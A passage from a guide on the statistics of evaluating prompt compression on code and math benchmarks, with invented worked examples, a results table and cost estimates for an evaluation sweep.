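Suppose the same invented model also tries 500 MBPP problems, loses 30 and gains 20. Its score falls by 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.8 to a gain of 0.8. The loss is significant on HumanEval but not on MBPP, and this difference in significance does not show that compression does more harm on HumanEval.

The right test, called a test for interaction, compares the two losses. The losses differ by 8.5 − 2.0 = 6.5 points. Their standard errors are 3.5 and 1.4, and because the benchmarks use different problems, the standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 1.4²) = 3.8. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 13.9 points, which includes zero, so the data don't establish that the true losses differ.

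The comparison can also depend on whether losses are measured in points or as a percentage of the original score. A fall from 90% to 80% and a fall from 50% to 40% are both 10 points, but the first model lost about 11% of its score and the second lost 20%. The plan should specify which measure matters.

Johnson rightly tested for an interaction between task type and amount of compression, but the reported F statistic and p-value are inconsistent. An F of 57.84 with 5 and 2,019 degrees of freedom implies a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰, while the paper gives 0.000108. The statistical model also has no term for the individual problem, so it treats results from the same problem at different lengths as unrelated.

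A mixed model avoids that fault by estimating a difficulty for each problem as well as the effects of the benchmark and the ratio. NIST applied this kind of analysis to 22 models on three benchmarks in a February 2026 report, AI 800-3. It found that the analysis often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. For a small sweep, McNemar's test and a comparison of the losses are easier to check by hand.

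### Put the evidence in one row

A useful results table has one row for each model, benchmark and ratio, with a separate table for each compression method. The rows below are invented and continue the same example. Arrows point from the full-prompt result to the shortened-prompt result.

| Model | Benchmark (problems) | Measured r | Pass rate | Lost / gained | Change in points (95% interval) | Question removed | Mean answer tokens | Capped | Extracted |
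|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | HumanEval (164) | 0.50 | 78.0% → 69.5% | 24 / 10 | −8.5 (−15.4 to −1.7) | 25% | 150 → 162 | 0% → 1% | 100% → 99% |
| A | MBPP (500) | 0.50 | 70.0% → 68.0% | 30 / 20 | −2.0 (−4.8 to 0.8) | 30% | 90 → 95 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| A | GSM8K (500) | 0.51 | 92.0% → 61.0% | 160 / 5 | −31.0 (−35.2 to −26.8) | 1% | 210 → 640 | 1% → 24% | 99% → 75% |

The HumanEval row supports a claim that this method lowered this model's score at r = 0.5, but not a claim about r = 0.6 or about code in general.

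The change in the MBPP row isn't significant, but that doesn't prove compression is harmless. To show that, the whole interval has to fall within a limit on the loss chosen in advance. This result would pass with a limit of 5 points but be inconclusive with a limit of 3.

GSM8K has the largest fall and the narrowest interval relative to the size of the fall, but its row is the least trustworthy. The program couldn't extract a quarter of the answers to the shortened prompts. If all of those answers were correct, the pass rate would be 86% and the fall only 6 points. The answers that hit the cap suggest that it was too low, so the GSM8K part of the sweep needs to be rerun.

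### What a sweep costs

A full version of this design has 18 conditions per model: the full prompt, a repeat of it, the prompt without its question, three lengths each of truncation and pruning, and three random draws at each of three lengths. With the 1,164 problems in the table, that is 20,952 calls per model. At 150 input tokens and 400 output tokens per call, the cost at May 2026 prices is about $45 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $135 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If long reasoning raised the output to 4,000 tokens per call, the Sonnet cost would be nearly $1,300.

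Open models need computer time instead. Adeyemi and colleagues used about 425 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) to test four small open models, roughly one hour per 1,080 answers. At that rate, one model's sweep would take about 19 GPU-hours. Reading the prompts may cost more than either. Twenty prompts for each combination of benchmark, method and length make 540, which would take nine hours to read at a minute each, but they only need to be read once for all models.

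The International Network doesn't specify which steps evaluators on a small budget should prioritize. For compression, it makes sense to drop lengths before controls. A smaller design could test one model at r = 0.5, using all 1,164 problems for the full prompt, truncation, pruning and a single random draw. The repeat of the full prompt and the run without the question could use 100 problems from each benchmark. This takes 5,256 calls, a quarter of the full design, and costs about $11 with Haiku. It can't find a threshold or rank models, but it can detect a large loss and show whether the pruner beats random deletion. If one benchmark shows a surprising result, evaluators can spend the savings on testing more lengths there.
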